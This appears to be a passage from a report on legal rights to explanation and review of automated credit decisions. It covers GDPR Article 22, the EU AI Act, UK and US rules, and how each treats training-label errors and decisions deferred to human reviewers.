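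When a person genuinely makes the decision on a deferred application, it is no longer solely automated, so the applicant's right under Article 22 to contest it no longer applies. The applicant may therefore get a better first decision but have fewer statutory rights against it. Lenders can correct this by voluntarily offering a second review.

In February 2025, the Court ruled on what explanation a customer was owed after a mobile-phone company turned her away because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The company that makes the assessment must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of her data it used and how. A complicated formula is not enough. The Court suggested that it could be sufficient to say how much the result would have changed if the person's data had been different.

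That standard does not extend to label errors. A lender could truthfully tell an applicant that $2,000 more income would have been enough for approval, without mentioning that relabeling three doubtful training records would also have been enough. If she asks about those records, the lender may object that they contain other people's data or trade secrets. The Court held that the company must then give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests.

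The EU's AI Act focuses more on how developers build and test systems. It classifies most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 10 requires training data to be as free of errors as possible. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, avoid relying on it too much and override its output. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, including resilience to errors and, where appropriate, measures against attackers who manipulate the training data.

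A certificate against label flips would be relevant evidence under Articles 10 and 15, but the Act doesn't mention one or set a number of wrong labels that a decision must withstand. Technical standards could supply these details, but they are late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies have published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and are still developing the rest.

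These requirements do not yet apply to credit scoring. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for a category that includes credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. Systems already in use by then come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, and it is unclear from the wording whether retraining a model on corrected labels would count. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

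The amendment does help lenders with one task from the previous section, checking whether they defer one ethnic group more often. This requires data on ethnicity, which EU law normally restricts. The European Parliament and Council extended an existing exception so that companies that use high-risk systems, as well as those that supply them, may process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

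Article 86 of the Act, whose wording appears in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, also gives people a right to an explanation. The right applies when an organization bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision significantly affects someone in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask the organization for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

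This right applies even when a decision is not solely automated, so it could help an applicant whose case went from the model to a reviewer. The lender would have to explain what part the model played, which might include saying that it abstained. But the wording does not require the lender to reveal that a few labels could have reversed the model's answer. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc predicts that the article will have limited practical effect because the equivalent right in the GDPR overshadows it.

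It is also unclear whether people can use Article 86 yet. *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a manual from the Austrian social ministry (Sozialministerium), gave 2 August 2026 as the article's starting date, and the 2026 amendment did not change the article. However, Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not apply to credit scoring until December 2027. A lender could argue that until then it has no high-risk system to explain.

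### British and American law

The UK loosened its rules on automated decisions with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the changes took effect in February 2026. Companies may now generally make significant decisions about people without human involvement, but strict limits remain when a decision uses sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. Companies must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

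The British safeguards apply when a decision has no meaningful human involvement, and the Act makes the extent of profiling relevant to that test. A reviewer who spends a few seconds approving the model's answer would probably not count as meaningful involvement. As under the GDPR, an applicant whose case gets a proper review loses the statutory right to challenge the decision as an automated one.

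In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, gives a lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. Deferring a case because the model abstained does not extend that deadline. At the lender with seven reviewers, the wait for review would reach 30 days after about 200 working days, when the backlog would be close to 1,500 cases.

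A lender that refuses an application must also give specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them. Saying that she failed to reach the required score is not enough. The reasons have to be the ones the lender actually used, so after a deferral they should come from the reviewer, not from the model whose answer the lender set aside. If the model made the decision, the notice has to give its main factors accurately, but the lender does not have to say whether correcting a few training labels would change those factors.

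California goes further for some companies. From 1 January 2027, its privacy regulations require businesses to notify people before using automated technology to replace human decision-making in significant matters, including lending. These businesses must also explain the logic on request and let people opt out. They don't have to offer the opt-out if people can appeal to a qualified person who has the authority to overturn the decision. The state's privacy law exempts data covered by the federal financial-privacy act, so many mortgage files will fall outside these rules.

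Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, would have given refused applicants a statement of the main reasons, a chance to correct their personal data and an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. The legislature later postponed the law, so the 2024 text is not a reliable guide to a lender's current duties. That text would not have addressed doubtful labels, because it let applicants correct only their own data. The applicant with three refusals among her neighbours would have had no right to correct any of the records that led to her refusal.
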